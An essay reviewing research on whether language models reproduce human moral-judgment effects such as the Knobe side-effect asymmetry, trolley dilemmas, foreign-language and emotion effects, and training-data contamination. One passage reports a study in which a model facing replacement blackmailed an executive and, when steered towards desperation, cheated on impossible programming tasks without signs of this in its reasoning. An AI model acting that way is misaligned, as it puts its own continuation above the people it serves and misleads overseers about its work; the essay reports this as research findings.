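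It seems doubtful that recent assistants show the asymmetry because they repeat Knobe's published story. When Liu and colleagues paraphrased the stories, agreement with people fell only from 0.968 to 0.924, and replacing the names of people, places and institutions with generic descriptions gave 0.916. The models may still have learned from human text how people use "intentionally", a word that might itself convey blame.

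The direction of the effect gives some support to shared processing, but the ratings themselves give less, since several assistants also rate good side effects as fairly intentional. Raimondi and colleagues kept the wording of the prompt fixed, so the demand reading remains largely untested here. The GPT-3.5 replication is a reason to vary the wording, though newer models may be less sensitive to the order of the options.

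A small amount of training can change a model's judgments in ways that nobody intended. When Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of whether a person or an AI wrote a news text to otherwise identical fine-tuning data, the model's answers improved for newspaper and textbook passages but became systematically wrong for chat messages. Researchers could test more directly whether the asymmetry comes from post-training by training copies of one base model on the same instructions, with and without examples that criticise people for causing harm. None of the training data would contain the word "intentionally". If the asymmetry grew only in the copies trained on criticism, that would be good evidence that models acquire it as a side effect of learning to condemn harm. If it grew equally in both, learning to follow instructions may be enough to bring out a pattern already present in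 the base model.

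## Can text-trained models show that a human moral effect comes from language?

Philosophers and psychologists have argued for over twenty years about why people call the chairman's harm intentional but not his help. They have attributed the asymmetry to the way people use words, to the concept of intentional action, or to blame and the feelings behind it. Language models offer a way to test some of these explanations, because they have learned from a vast amount of human writing but have no body, childhood or evolutionary history. If a model trained only on text shows the same asymmetry, language may be enough to explain it.

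### The sufficiency argument

The argument has four steps:

1. The model learned only from text.
2. The model shows the effect.
3. So learning from text is enough to produce the effect in at least one kind of learner.
4. So nothing that the model lacks is necessary for the effect.

The conclusion counts against any theory that only a creature with a body, an evolved moral module or feelings could show the effect. People may still show it because of those things, just as they do arithmetic with neurons even though a pocket calculator does it without them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Innateness and Language* describes similar arguments about grammar as possibility proofs, since they show that data can be enough for a learner, not that people learn that way.

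Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, tested the argument on judgments about what someone believes. In one story, Sean puts a book in a box, and Anna moves it to a basket, either while he watches or while he is away. The story ends with an unfinished sentence, such as "Sean goes to get the book from the". The researchers wrote new stories, which could not have been in GPT-3's training data. GPT-3 favoured the location that fitted Sean's belief 74.5% of the time, and people named that location 82.7% of the time. Training on text was therefore enough to produce some sensitivity to false beliefs.

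They then tested whether GPT-3 could account for all of people's sensitivity to what Sean knew. They predicted each person's answer from GPT-3's probabilities, then added whether Sean had seen the move. This improved the prediction, so people were responding to his knowledge in a way that the probabilities didn't capture. The same method would work for the side-effect asymmetry, but it would need many pairs of stories, because with only one pair the model's probability and the kind of side effect would always change together.

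No model so far has clearly shown the side-effect asymmetry after learning only from text. Assistants show it, but they have also learned from people's preferences, and a rater's preference may come from anger at the chairman. Base models have learned only from text, but the asymmetry was weak or absent in the six that Raimondi and colleagues tested. To avoid the influence of raters' preferences, Trott and colleagues excluded models trained on human feedback, but their GPT-3 had extra training on instructions. When the models had to produce the missing word, GPT-3 scored 73.4% and the largest base model scored 60.4%.

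Because the assistants have no bodies, they support the weaker conclusion that a learner can pick up the asymmetry from text and other people's preferences without a body of its own.

### Why people might call the harm intentional

The philosophers Adams and Steadman proposed in 2004 that the asymmetry comes from what people convey by "intentionally", not from what they think the chairman did. Saying that he didn't harm the environment intentionally usually suggests to listeners that he isn't to blame, so participants who blame him avoid saying it, even if they don't believe that he acted intentionally. Saying that the other chairman didn't help the environment intentionally excuses nobody, so participants are free to say it. This explanation is pragmatic, meaning that it concerns how people use words in conversation.

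Knobe thinks moral evaluation affects the concept of intentional action itself. On his view, people who see the side effect as bad really do think the chairman brought it about intentionally. In *Intention, Intentional Action and Moral Considerations*, a reply to Adams and Steadman, he conceded that his first experiment couldn't rule out the pragmatic account, and looked for a question that avoids the word "intentionally". He relied on the fact that people explain an action by its purpose only if they regard it as intentional. For example, when a man trips on his way to the fridge, it sounds wrong to say he "tripped in order to get a beer".

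Knobe therefore asked 77 people in a Manhattan park how it sounded to say that the chairman harmed, or helped, the environment "in order to increase profits". On a scale from −3 (sounds wrong) to 3 (sounds right), the average was 0.6 for "harmed" and −1 for "helped". Rejecting the sentence about harm wouldn't excuse the chairman, so Knobe concluded that pragmatics alone probably couldn't explain the difference. An average of 0.6 shows only mild acceptance, though, whereas a large majority call the harm intentional.

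In a second experiment, Knobe gave each of 63 people one of the two stories and asked either whether the chairman acted intentionally or whether the result was his intention. When the chairman harmed the environment, 87% said he did it intentionally, but only 29% said it was his intention. When he helped it, the figures were 20% and 0%. Most people seem to think someone can harm the environment intentionally without having the intention to harm it.

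In *Can Unintended Side Effects be Intentional?*, Guglielmo and Malle (2010) suspected that people call bad side effects intentional because they are asked a yes-or-no question. When participants could choose between several descriptions of what an agent had done, they rarely chose one that made a bad side effect intentional. They distinguished between causing it "knowingly" and causing it "intentionally", even when the act was immoral. On this account, neither "yes" nor "no" fits what participants want to say when they mean "knowingly". *Understanding Side-Effect Intentionality Asymmetries* (2020) also attributes the effect to the question. Its four experiments suggest that people take the question literally when it is about helping but not when it is about harming.

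The dispute continues. *Can the Knobe Effect Be Explained Away?* (Cova, Lantian and Boudesseul, 2016) defends the effect against the objection that participants' answers don't reflect what they think. In later experiments, people who had already had the chance to blame the chairman still tended to agree that he harmed the environment intentionally. This is a problem for the pragmatic account, which implies that the chance to blame him should have removed the pressure to call the harm intentional.

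### Testing the accounts on a model

All three accounts fit the original result, so giving a model the original question can't distinguish between them. They make different predictions when the question changes. The table shows what each account predicts if the model's asymmetry has the source that the account proposes for people.

| Change | Pragmatic account | Knobe's account | Guglielmo and Malle's account |
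|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about "in order to" instead of "intentionally" | Asymmetry shrinks | Asymmetry persists | Asymmetry shrinks |
| Let the model blame the chairman before asking | Asymmetry shrinks | Asymmetry persists | Asymmetry persists |
| Offer "knowingly" as well as "intentionally" | Answers about harm move to "knowingly", if that conveys enough blame | Many answers about harm stay with "intentionally" | Answers about harm move to "knowingly" |

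Knobe's question about the chairman's intention would be a sensible first test. A model that has learned to condemn polluters might agree with any accusation against one. Suppose that when the question uses "intentionally", the model says "yes" 90% of the time for harm and 20% for help, and that when the question asks about his intention, it says "yes" 85% of the time for harm and 10% for help. Its gaps would be 70 and 75 percentage points, compared with 67 and 29 for Knobe's participants. The model would closely match people on the famous question but not on a close variant, so it would be a poor guide to any of the three accounts.

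Raimondi and colleagues kept their wording fixed, so their results can't support one account over another. No one seems to have published a study of models that makes the changes in the table.

Even a clear result would be direct evidence only about the model. Suppose the asymmetry disappears once the model has blamed the chairman. Writers who blame someone may rarely add that he acted unintentionally, and a model could learn this pattern without any wish to avoid excusing him. The result would show that a pragmatic pattern in text can produce the asymmetry, which would make the pragmatic account of people's judgments more plausible but wouldn't establish it.

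### Text contains the results of other processes

The main objection to the sufficiency argument is that text records judgments that people reached by other means. A model can learn from text that lemons are sour, but it doesn't follow that people learned it from text, or that anyone would have written it if nobody could taste. Similarly, anger at executives who pollute rivers might lead people to write that the executives did it deliberately. A model trained on their writing could then show the asymmetry without having anything like anger, even though the asymmetry would not exist if people had never been angry.

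Trott and colleagues accept this point about beliefs. People might use an innate capacity to work out what others believe, and models might learn to imitate its results. The sufficiency argument therefore has to separate what the learner needs from what the people who produced the text needed. If the asymmetry is present in text, a child might pick it up from the way adults talk, without a dedicated module for it, but the argument doesn't explain why adults talk that way.

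Another difficulty is that models learn from far more words than children do. Trott and colleagues cite estimates that a child hears 30 to 110 million words by the age of ten, whereas GPT-3 was trained on more than 200 billion, about 2,000 times the upper estimate. Young children already show the side-effect asymmetry. If a model needs hundreds of billions of words to learn a pattern, a child may not hear enough to learn it the same way, although children also learn from seeing who gets hurt and who gets told off.

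Researchers who study grammar have dealt with this by training models on a human-sized amount of text. *BabyLM's First Constructions* (2025) reports that such models learn a variety of grammatical constructions, but cautions that the text is realistic only in amount, not in kind. A moral version would be harder because a model that small may be unable to follow a vignette. In Trott and colleagues' tests, the smallest versions of GPT-3 did no better than chance on the stories about beliefs.

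### What selective failures can show

Defenders of the argument can reply that models reproduce only some human effects. If models reproduced all of them, the matches would show little beyond skill at imitation. But if a model shows one effect and lacks another, this suggests that text carries the first better than the second. For example, the early models that Nie and colleagues tested matched people's judgments on some moral factors, but not clearly on whether harm was a means or a side effect.

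In a more recent example, *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) reports a mismatch in the motives behind human-like verdicts. The researchers found it in four frontier models and five models from earlier work, but examined the mechanism in only one open model. Someone could argue that training on text is enough to produce human-like verdicts but not a human-like view of malice.

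I think this reply is weaker than it first appears, because a model can lack an effect for reasons unrelated to language. For instance, post-training might discourage assistants from attributing malice even if the base model had learned to do so. People may also leave out what they think is obvious when they write. Or the model may not be capable enough. GPT-4 later distinguished means from side effects in Fränken and colleagues' stories, so the earlier failure was not evidence that text lacks the distinction.

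A success is therefore more lasting evidence than a failure. If one text-only model shows an effect, and the researchers have ruled out leaks and shortcuts, that proves text is sufficient, even if later models don't show the effect. A failure shows only that a particular model didn't produce the effect with the training and prompt it was given. Trott and colleagues concluded from GPT-3's shortfall that language exposure can't fully explain how people track beliefs, but they limited this claim to the statistics reflected in GPT-3. GPT-4 came out while they were revising the paper.

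### Changing what the model learns from

Controlling the training text would give better evidence. Researchers have compared base models with post-trained ones on human moral effects such as omission bias and the side-effect asymmetry, but they do not appear to have trained models on altered text to test where these effects come from.

Base models learn moral distinctions from text. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* found that the hidden states of seven base models separated all five categories of moral concern it examined, though the threshold was low (a score above 0.55, where 0.5 is chance). Post-training altered this structure but didn't create it. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) followed a small model, OLMo-2 1B, through 37 checkpoints saved during pretraining. By step 1,000, a probe could detect a change in a single loaded word, such as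 "betrayed" in place of "greeted". Moral meaning that depended on several words together took until about step 5,000, and the probe's accuracy levelled off near 0.77, compared with 0.97 for single words. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) found that the layout of moral concepts in the same model also formed early.

These studies show when moral representations appear, but not which text produced them or whether they lead to human-like judgments. A natural next step would be to run the chairman stories at each checkpoint, using a measure sensitive enough for base models. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) used an algorithm that searches for moral labels that fit together according to a model's own predictions. On two benchmarks, the algorithm labelled cases better than base models or chatbots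 given ordinary prompts.

Models trained only on old text offer another control. Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model, learned from 260 billion tokens of English published before 1930, so its pretraining data should not include Knobe's experiment. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists several such models, some with downloadable base versions. If one of these base models showed the asymmetry, ordinary writing from before the experiment would be enough to produce it. Knobe's story would need rewriting, perhaps with a mill owner and a river, because "the environment" was not yet a common political cause.

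Nobody seems to have run this test. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) collected moral verdicts from Talkie, but they had people predict the verdicts to study beliefs about the past. They also point out that no available model differs from a historical one only in its cutoff date. So if Talkie lacked the asymmetry, the cause could be its old text, its smaller size or the errors made when software reads scanned pages.

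The most direct test would be to train the same model on two versions of a corpus, one left as ordinary text and one altered. To alter it, the researcher would remove passages that describe bad side effects as intentional, or add passages until good side effects are described as intentional just as often. If the asymmetry were smaller in the model trained on the altered text, those passages would be a cause of it. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) matched one model's English moral answers to similar training documents and traced 96.4% of those documents to pretraining, but this kind of matching can't establish that the documents caused the answers.

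Training a model from scratch for each hypothesis takes a lot of computing power. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) instead ran ten experiments in a single training run. They retrained a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model on 210 billion tokens, changing 1.8% of the data, and compared it with the original. One experiment added texts about invented entities and another added maths problems, but none concerned moral judgment. The run reproduced the findings of five earlier studies, and the changes had little effect on the model's overall performance.

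Two of their results would matter for a moral version of the experiment. Including benchmark questions four times in the training data raised the model's score on them by about one percentage point, compared with 19 points for questions included 144 times. Adding a handful of passages about the chairman might therefore have no effect, and the researcher would learn little from the failure. Removing passages is difficult too. In another experiment, the model completed 74.4% of the test sequences word for word, although it had never seen those exact sequences. Deleting every sentence that calls a side effect intentional may therefore leave enough related text for the model to learn the pattern anyway.

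Moral hypotheses may also be harder to test together in one training run. Bordt and Pawelczyk continued the training of existing models to check whether their experiments interfered with each other, and found negligible interference. But invented entities and maths problems are largely unrelated, whereas stories that blame people for accidents could easily change how a model judges side effects and omissions. It would probably be safer to combine one moral experiment with several unrelated ones than to test all the moral effects in the same run.

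## How can emotion-linked moral effects appear in a system without a body?

Anger at polluters may be one source of the side-effect asymmetry, but some psychologists think emotion produces many of our moral judgments. If they are right, a judge without emotions would answer some cases differently. Language models have no bodies, so their answers could be evidence for or against this view, but only if we can tell whether something else in the models affects their judgments the way emotion affects ours.

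### The evidence from people

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt proposed in 2001 that moral judgments come mainly from quick, emotional intuitions, and that people mostly reason afterwards to justify what they already think. Joshua Greene's dual-process theory gives reasoning a larger part. *Your Morals Depend on Language* (Costa, Foucart and colleagues, 2014) describes it as a theory in which automatic emotional reactions usually favour protecting individual rights (the "deontological" answer), while slower, controlled reasoning favours the greater good (the "utilitarian" answer). On this theory, most people refuse to push the man off the footbridge but accept throwing a switch because the idea of pushing him upsets them more.

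Some of the best-known evidence linking emotion to moral judgment comes from patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a part of the frontal lobes important for processing emotion. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of such studies, reports that these patients answer most moral dilemmas normally. But when a dilemma involves personally causing someone serious injury, they choose the utilitarian option more often and more quickly than other people. Their skin conductance, which rises with emotional arousal, also responds less. *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) found the reverse in patients with damage to the hippocampus, who were more aroused and approved the utilitarian option less often.

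People in the first group do not simply lack emotion. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer, which leaves both with nothing. *The role of social cognition in decision making* notes that patients with ventromedial damage reject unfair offers more often than other people do, which looks like too much emotion rather than too little. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a critique of Greene's theory, discusses a study of six patients with damage in an area that Greene had linked to utilitarian control. According to his theory, this damage should have made utilitarian answers rarer, but the patients gave more of them.

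People also answer differently in a foreign language. Costa and colleagues gave the footbridge and switch cases to 725 students, some native speakers of Spanish and some of English. Only 18% would push the man when they read the case in their native language, compared with 44% in the foreign one. Approval of the switch barely differed, at 81% and 80%. If the students had guessed more in the foreign language, approval of the switch should have fallen towards 50%. Culture doesn't explain the result either, because English speakers were more willing to push in Spanish, and Spanish speakers in English. Costa and colleagues concluded that a foreign language weakens the emotional reaction to pushing.

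Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015) tested that explanation in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment* by asking 152 native Chinese speakers how distressing they found each case. Those who read the cases in English were less distressed by both, but they were more willing to approve of the action only in the footbridge case. People also found the switch case slightly more distressing than the footbridge case (5.30 and 4.96 out of 7). Differences in distress did not account for the effect of language. Geipel and colleagues suggest that a foreign language instead makes it harder for people to draw on the norms they know. This fits experiments described in *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019), where a second language weakened people's deontological inclinations without strengthening their utilitarian ones.

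The evidence on passing moods is mixed too. *The dual-process approach to human sociality* cites an experiment in which people who had just been put in a good mood were more willing to sacrifice the man on the footbridge. In 2005, Thalia Wheatley and Haidt reported that people condemned more harshly when hypnosis made them feel disgust, but a 2015 meta-analysis by Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin found only weak support for the idea that disgust has this effect. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) describes the size and reliability of some of these effects as still debated.

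### What should a judge without emotions do?

If Greene is right, a judge that can reason about outcomes but has no emotional reactions should approve of pushing the man about as readily as throwing the switch, since each saves five people and kills one. Its judgments shouldn't depend on mood, because it has none, or on how much emotion a language evokes. Haidt's theory is harder to apply. A judge without intuitions would have none to justify by reasoning, so it might have no stable moral views.

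Even so, some models refuse to endorse pushing the man, which fits the reluctance about personal force that Nie and colleagues found in ChatGPT and GPT-4.

A model's refusal to push is weak evidence of anything like emotion, though. *Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng, 2024) points out that in the standard dilemmas the utilitarian option is also the one that requires action, so someone who dislikes acting will give the deontological answer whatever they think about killing. The paper describes a version in which the utilitarian option is to do nothing. The man is about to fall off the bridge, which would stop the trolley, and you can save him by grabbing his arm. Someone who follows the norm against letting him die will grab him, while someone who prefers inaction will neither push him nor grab him. Assistants often prefer inaction more strongly than people do, so we need to know what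 a model does here and in the switch case before we can interpret its refusal to push.

If a model approves of the switch, rejects the push and grabs the man's arm, a simple preference for inaction can't explain its answers, but several other explanations remain. Greene could be wrong about why people reject the push, or the model could have some internal state that functions like an emotional reaction. The model could also have learned its verdicts from text by people whose emotions produced them, which is the main weakness of the sufficiency argument. Post-training that discourages endorsing violence could also produce the same verdicts.

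### Moral judgment in different languages

The foreign-language effect looks like a promising test because a researcher can easily give a model the same case in several languages. Models do change their verdicts between languages. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) describes a case in which wealthy parents won't support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents in English and sided with them in Chinese.

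Li and colleagues varied the language of the case separately from the language of the model's written reasoning. Nine models judged cases from Reddit and from a Chinese collection in all four combinations of English and Chinese. Changing the reasoning language shifted the verdicts by an average of 7.2 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for changing the case language. Experiments like Costa and colleagues' can't separate these effects because the experimenter doesn't control which language a participant thinks in.

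This is not yet a foreign-language effect. Li and colleagues got the model to reason in Chinese with instructions such as saying it was a native Chinese speaker who thinks only in Chinese, which is the opposite of making the language foreign. It is also unclear what a model's native language would be. English dominates the training data of many models, but a model learns all its languages from text, so none of them has the link to childhood and family that might make a person's first language more emotional.

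Other studies suggest explanations that don't involve emotion:

- A model may simply be worse at the task in some languages. Khandelwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?*, found that ChatGPT's moral reasoning in Hindi scored no better than random answers, whereas GPT-4's judgments varied little between languages.
- A language may bring certain background assumptions with it. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) compared ratings in nine languages and found that they diverged most when a case only hinted at what the institutions in it were like. When the case described the institutions explicitly, the divergence fell to about the level of cases that didn't mention them.
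- A language may be associated with a particular subject. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that models from the Claude and Gemini families were less willing to launch nuclear weapons when they had to reason in Japanese. Japanese writing about Hiroshima and Nagasaki is an obvious possible reason, though the study did not test it.

Costa and colleagues used the switch case to rule out guessing, and tested native speakers of each language to rule out culture. A similar study could take some models trained mainly on English and others trained mainly on, say, Chinese, and give them the footbridge and switch cases in both languages. If both kinds of model were more willing to push in their weaker language, but no more willing to throw the switch, that would resemble the human effect. Geipel and colleagues' explanation would then be the more natural one, since a model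 could have trouble retrieving norms in its weaker language even if it had no emotions.

### Adding emotion words to a case

Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, tested the influence of emotion more directly. They took 4,678 everyday situations from Reddit on which people's moral views differ, such as buying a purebred puppy from a breeder instead of adopting one from a shelter. GPT-5.1 then wrote two new versions of each, one with a positive emotion and one with a negative one, without explaining the emotion or changing the action. In the puppy case, the narrator buys the dog "feeling joy" or "feeling remorse". Seven models rated how acceptable each version was, from 1 to 7.

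A second set of 1,008 cases, arranged in groups of four similar claims, tested whether emotions could reverse a clear moral distinction. Two claims in each group were reasonable and two were unreasonable. In one group, the narrator expects a boyfriend to pay for dinner because it is their anniversary, because it is the narrator's birthday, because his brother has died, or because the narrator cheated on him. Saim and Jiang added the same emotion to all four claims and counted a reversal if the model's ranking of the two pairs changed.

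| | Shift with a positive emotion | Shift with a negative emotion | Orderings reversed (positive, negative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | 18%, 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | 11%, 20% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 | 14%, 16% |
| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 | 3%, 4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | 7%, 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | 4%, 3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | 3%, 4% |
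| Four people | +0.20 | +0.25 | Not tested |

Saim and Jiang conclude that positive emotions raise acceptability and negative ones lower it, and that smaller models are more susceptible. Their table supports the claim about size fairly well, but only four of the seven models moved in the expected direction for both kinds of emotion. Much of the irregularity comes from remorse, which generally made an action more acceptable, and relief, which often made it less so. Without those two emotions, all seven models shifted in the expected directions, though Gemini-3-Flash's rise with positive emotions was only 0.01 and GPT-OSS-20B's fall with negative ones was only 0.04.

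The people in the study showed no such systematic shift, which Saim and Jiang take as a difference between models and humans. But only four people took part, rating 100 situations each. Their ratings rose by an average of 0.25 for negative emotions, largely because one person's rose by 0.85. The other three had an average rise of about 0.04. Only one of the four showed the expected pattern for both kinds of emotion, so the study gives some reason to doubt that people react as Qwen-3-8B does, but it is too small to show much about people in general. All four did agree with the models about remorse.

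The instructions may also have enlarged the models' shifts. The models had to consider how much the added emotion changed the action's acceptability and write a sentence comparing the emotional version with the original. This could imply that the emotion was supposed to matter. Adding a neutral phrase, such as "on my way home", would show how much the ratings move when a case changes in a way that shouldn't matter.

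### Whose emotion is it?

Saim and Jiang use the theory that people treat their own feelings as information about whatever they are evaluating. This theory is hard to apply to their cases because the emotion belongs to the person being judged, rather than to the person judging, as in the human experiments on mood and disgust.

A narrator's emotion is also morally relevant. Someone who angrily cuts off a teenage daughter's internet access may be punishing her, while someone who does it out of compassion is probably trying to protect her. A judge with no emotions could sensibly rate the two differently, because the narrator's emotion is evidence of motive and character. Saim and Jiang explain the odd results similarly. Remorse suggests that the narrator recognises having done wrong, and relief suggests that the narrator expected trouble. Remorse did not lower the model's ratings as anger and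 disgust did, though it should have if negative words simply put the model into something like a bad mood.

Varying where the disgust appears could separate the two explanations. The narrator could feel it in one version, a stranger across the street could feel it in another, and a third could put an unrelated, disgusting passage before the case. The effect should appear only in the first version if it comes from an inference about character, but in all three if it comes from a change in the model's own state, assuming the model has such a state.

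### Telling a model to feel, or changing its hidden state

Tak and colleagues tried to give the emotion to the judge. They did this in two ways, mostly with small open models in reasoning mode. One was to tell the model in the prompt to pretend to feel a certain emotion. The other was steering, with a direction *v* for each emotion that they derived from a collection of emotional and neutral texts:

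new hidden state = old hidden state + β × *v* / (length of *v*)

A larger β means stronger steering. The prompt says nothing about emotion, so the model can't simply follow an instruction to act afraid.

Telling a model to feel fear and steering it towards fear led to different kinds of reasoning. In one test, a model had to choose between saving one life for certain and an option with a 25% chance of saving five lives and a 75% chance of saving three. The second option is better whatever happens. A model told to feel fear recognised this but still chose to save one life, because it decided that its answer should reflect the fear it was pretending to have. When Tak and colleagues steered a model towards fear in a choice about money, it wrote "I'm shaking" and worried that the money might not arrive. It also repeated itself and lost track of the question, so strong steering may partly damage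 a model's reasoning, not just make it fearful.

Telling the models to feel an emotion usually had a large, often extreme, effect. Telling one model to feel even mild fear made it refuse every gamble. Steering had smaller, more gradual effects that looked more like people's but were less reliable. Tak and colleagues suggest that a model told to feel an emotion applies a theory of how emotions affect people, whereas steering is closer to changing the state from which the model judges.

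The disgust test used short cases about harm, fairness and purity, such as a man who cooks and eats his dog after a car kills it. The models rated, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed with each of four claims: the act was wrong, it deserved punishment, it was harmful, and it had bad consequences. The average of the first two ratings measured condemnation, and the average of the last two measured perceived harm. Telling the models to feel disgust and steering them towards it both increased condemnation overall. The models still condemned more harmful acts more strongly, so disgust didn't override their assessment of harm.

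Models that condemn more when disgusted match the classic claim about people, but the evidence for that claim is weak. If passing disgust has little effect on people's judgments, these models resemble a popular belief about disgust more than they resemble people. That is easy to explain when a model is told to feel disgust, because it can act on the belief. Steering is harder to explain this way. However, agreeing with the statements about wrongness and punishment always meant condemning the act, so a steering direction that made the model agree more with everything would produce the same result. Tak and colleagues also asked models whether they agreed with "I would engage in this behavior", which could serve as a check. Real condemnation should lower agreement with that statement, while a general tendency to agree should raise it.

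It is also unclear whether each direction represents a single emotion. Steering models towards anger tended to make them assign more blame and punishment, as anger does in people, but in some models this effect disappeared or reversed when Tak and colleagues turned reasoning off. Steering towards anger also often made models recommend *more* public assistance for people in financial trouble, whereas angry people recommend less. Tak and colleagues suspect that their anger direction mixes personal anger with moral outrage or compassion.

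### Emotion concepts in Claude

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) applied similar methods to a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers listed 171 emotion words, from "happy" to "brooding", and had the model write short stories about characters who felt each emotion. They fed the stories back into the model and recorded its internal activity. They identified a characteristic pattern of activity for each emotion, which they call an emotion vector.

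The vectors responded to more than emotional words. When a user said they had taken Tylenol and asked for advice, the "afraid" vector became more active as the dose rose to dangerous levels, even though only the number in the message changed. Luo Lab's *How Emotions Affect LLMs*, a summary by a Stanford neuroscience lab, adds that when a text had several characters, the model represented their emotions separately. The vectors mostly reflected whatever the model was writing about at that point, and did not track a lasting mood.

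Steering with the vectors changed the model's behavior. In one test, the model played an email assistant that was about to be replaced and had learned that the executive responsible was having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed him 22% of the time across a set of such scenarios. Steering towards "desperate" increased that rate, and steering towards "calm" reduced it. Moderate steering towards "angry" also increased blackmail, but with strong steering the model revealed the affair to the whole company and so lost its leverage. In programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, steering towards "desperate" increased cheating, sometimes without any sign of emotion in the model's written reasoning.

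The "desperate" vector was also active without steering, while the model was reasoning toward blackmail and after it repeatedly failed at a programming task. This makes it more likely that the model normally uses the vector, something steering alone can't show.

Anthropic calls these patterns "functional emotions", meaning they influence behaviour in some of the ways that emotions influence people. It says that the model inherited the vectors from pretraining and that post-training changed when they become active. For example, "gloomy" and "reflective" became more active, and "enthusiastic" less. This suggests that the absorbed-text and post-training explanations of emotion-linked effects could both be partly right. Anthropic does not claim that Claude feels anything, or that its functional emotions work like emotions in a human brain.

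These experiments measure what the model does and prefers, not how it judges other people. A model that blackmails more when steered towards desperation might still judge the chairman or the man on the footbridge as it did before.

### Knowing, using and feeling

Together, these studies give good evidence that models have learned how emotion and moral judgment go together. They treat remorse as mitigating, as people do, and a model told to be angry or afraid can predict how an angry or frightened person might answer. A model could have this knowledge without feeling any emotion, just as a novelist can know how a jealous husband would behave without being jealous. The knowledge would be enough to produce most of Saim and Jiang's results.

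There is less evidence that an internal representation of emotion *drives* a model's moral judgments. Anthropic's experiments provide strong evidence that such representations affect conduct, and Tak and colleagues found that steering towards disgust or anger can change moral ratings. But researchers lack evidence that emotion representations shape moral verdicts when nobody has altered them. To look for it, a researcher could imitate the brain-damage studies by finding the directions that become active when a model reads about pushing the man, removing them from its hidden states, and asking for its judgment again. If its approval of pushing rose towards its approval of using the switch, while its answers to other questions stayed the same, its objection to pushing would depend on something that works like an emotional reaction.

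None of these experiments can show whether a model feels anything. A "desperate" vector would raise the rate of blackmail whether or not the model experienced anything. The model's own reports can't answer the question either, because it was trained on many human descriptions of feelings. In The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?*, Nicole Rust compares functional emotion to computer memory, which stores and retrieves information without any experience of remembering. Rust argues that something like emotion can exist without feelings, because there is no evidence that Claude has them, but a lack of evidence doesn't show that feelings are absent. Theories that identify emotion with the perception of bodily changes imply that a language model has no emotions, while theories that define emotion by what it does leave the possibility open. Rust notes that researchers still disagree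 about what emotions are in people.

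## Has the model already seen the experiment?

The trolley cases and Knobe's chairman case appear in textbooks, lecture notes, newspaper articles and blog posts as well as in the original papers, so a model trained on much of the internet has probably seen them many times. If it calls the chairman's harm intentional, it may be repeating text from its training data instead of judging the case. Hagendorff and colleagues consider this a weakness of many machine psychology studies, which give models the published prompts without changing the wording or task order.

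### Three kinds of exposure

A model's training data can contain a moral effect in three forms: the exact vignette, the published finding about it, and a pattern spread through ordinary moral talk. Only the first two are contamination. If Knobe had never run his experiment, a model that relied on his story or his results would not show the asymmetry, but a model that learned from ordinary moral talk still would. Contamination spoils an experiment because the model may be repeating answers it has already seen. Learning the pattern from ordinary writing doesn't spoil the experiment, because this is the absorbed-text reading, one of the explanations the experiment is supposed to test.

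A model can know a lot about a test without being able to recite it. In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models the names and item numbers of four psychological questionnaires, including one about moral values, and asked for the text of each item. On average, the models' attempts were about as similar to the real items (0.31) as a generic definition of the trait would have been (0.32). But when the models saw an item, they identified the trait it measured almost perfectly (0.94 out of 1). Han and colleagues count this as contamination, although a careful reader could often work out what an item measures without having seen it before. Some models remembered much more than others. GPT-5 supplied the missing keyword for 79% of the items, compared with an average of 39%.

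The wording of a prompt can make a model more likely to draw on what it has read. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) warns that the phrase "You know the Trolley Problem" may trigger a trained default answer, and compares a prompt containing that phrase with one that describes the trolley without naming the problem.

### Changing one word

In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Sarah Schröder and colleagues tested whether models respond to the meaning of a moral scenario or to its familiar wording. Earlier research had found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's ratings and people's on 464 published scenarios. Schröder and colleagues wrote a second version of 30 of these, with similar words but a different meaning. They asked 374 people in the US to rate either the originals or the new versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical).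 They gave both sets to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-70B and Centaur, a version of that Llama model further trained on human choices.

In one original scenario, Person X cuts off a local elder's beard "to shame him". In the new version, he does it "to shave him". People's average rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's went from −3.90 to −3.82. In another pair, a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners became a campaign to release rightfully convicted ones. People's average rating fell from 2.60 to −1.35, while GPT-4o-mini's went from 3.86 to 3.81. Across the 30 pairs, people's average rating changed sign eight times, and GPT-4o-mini's never did.

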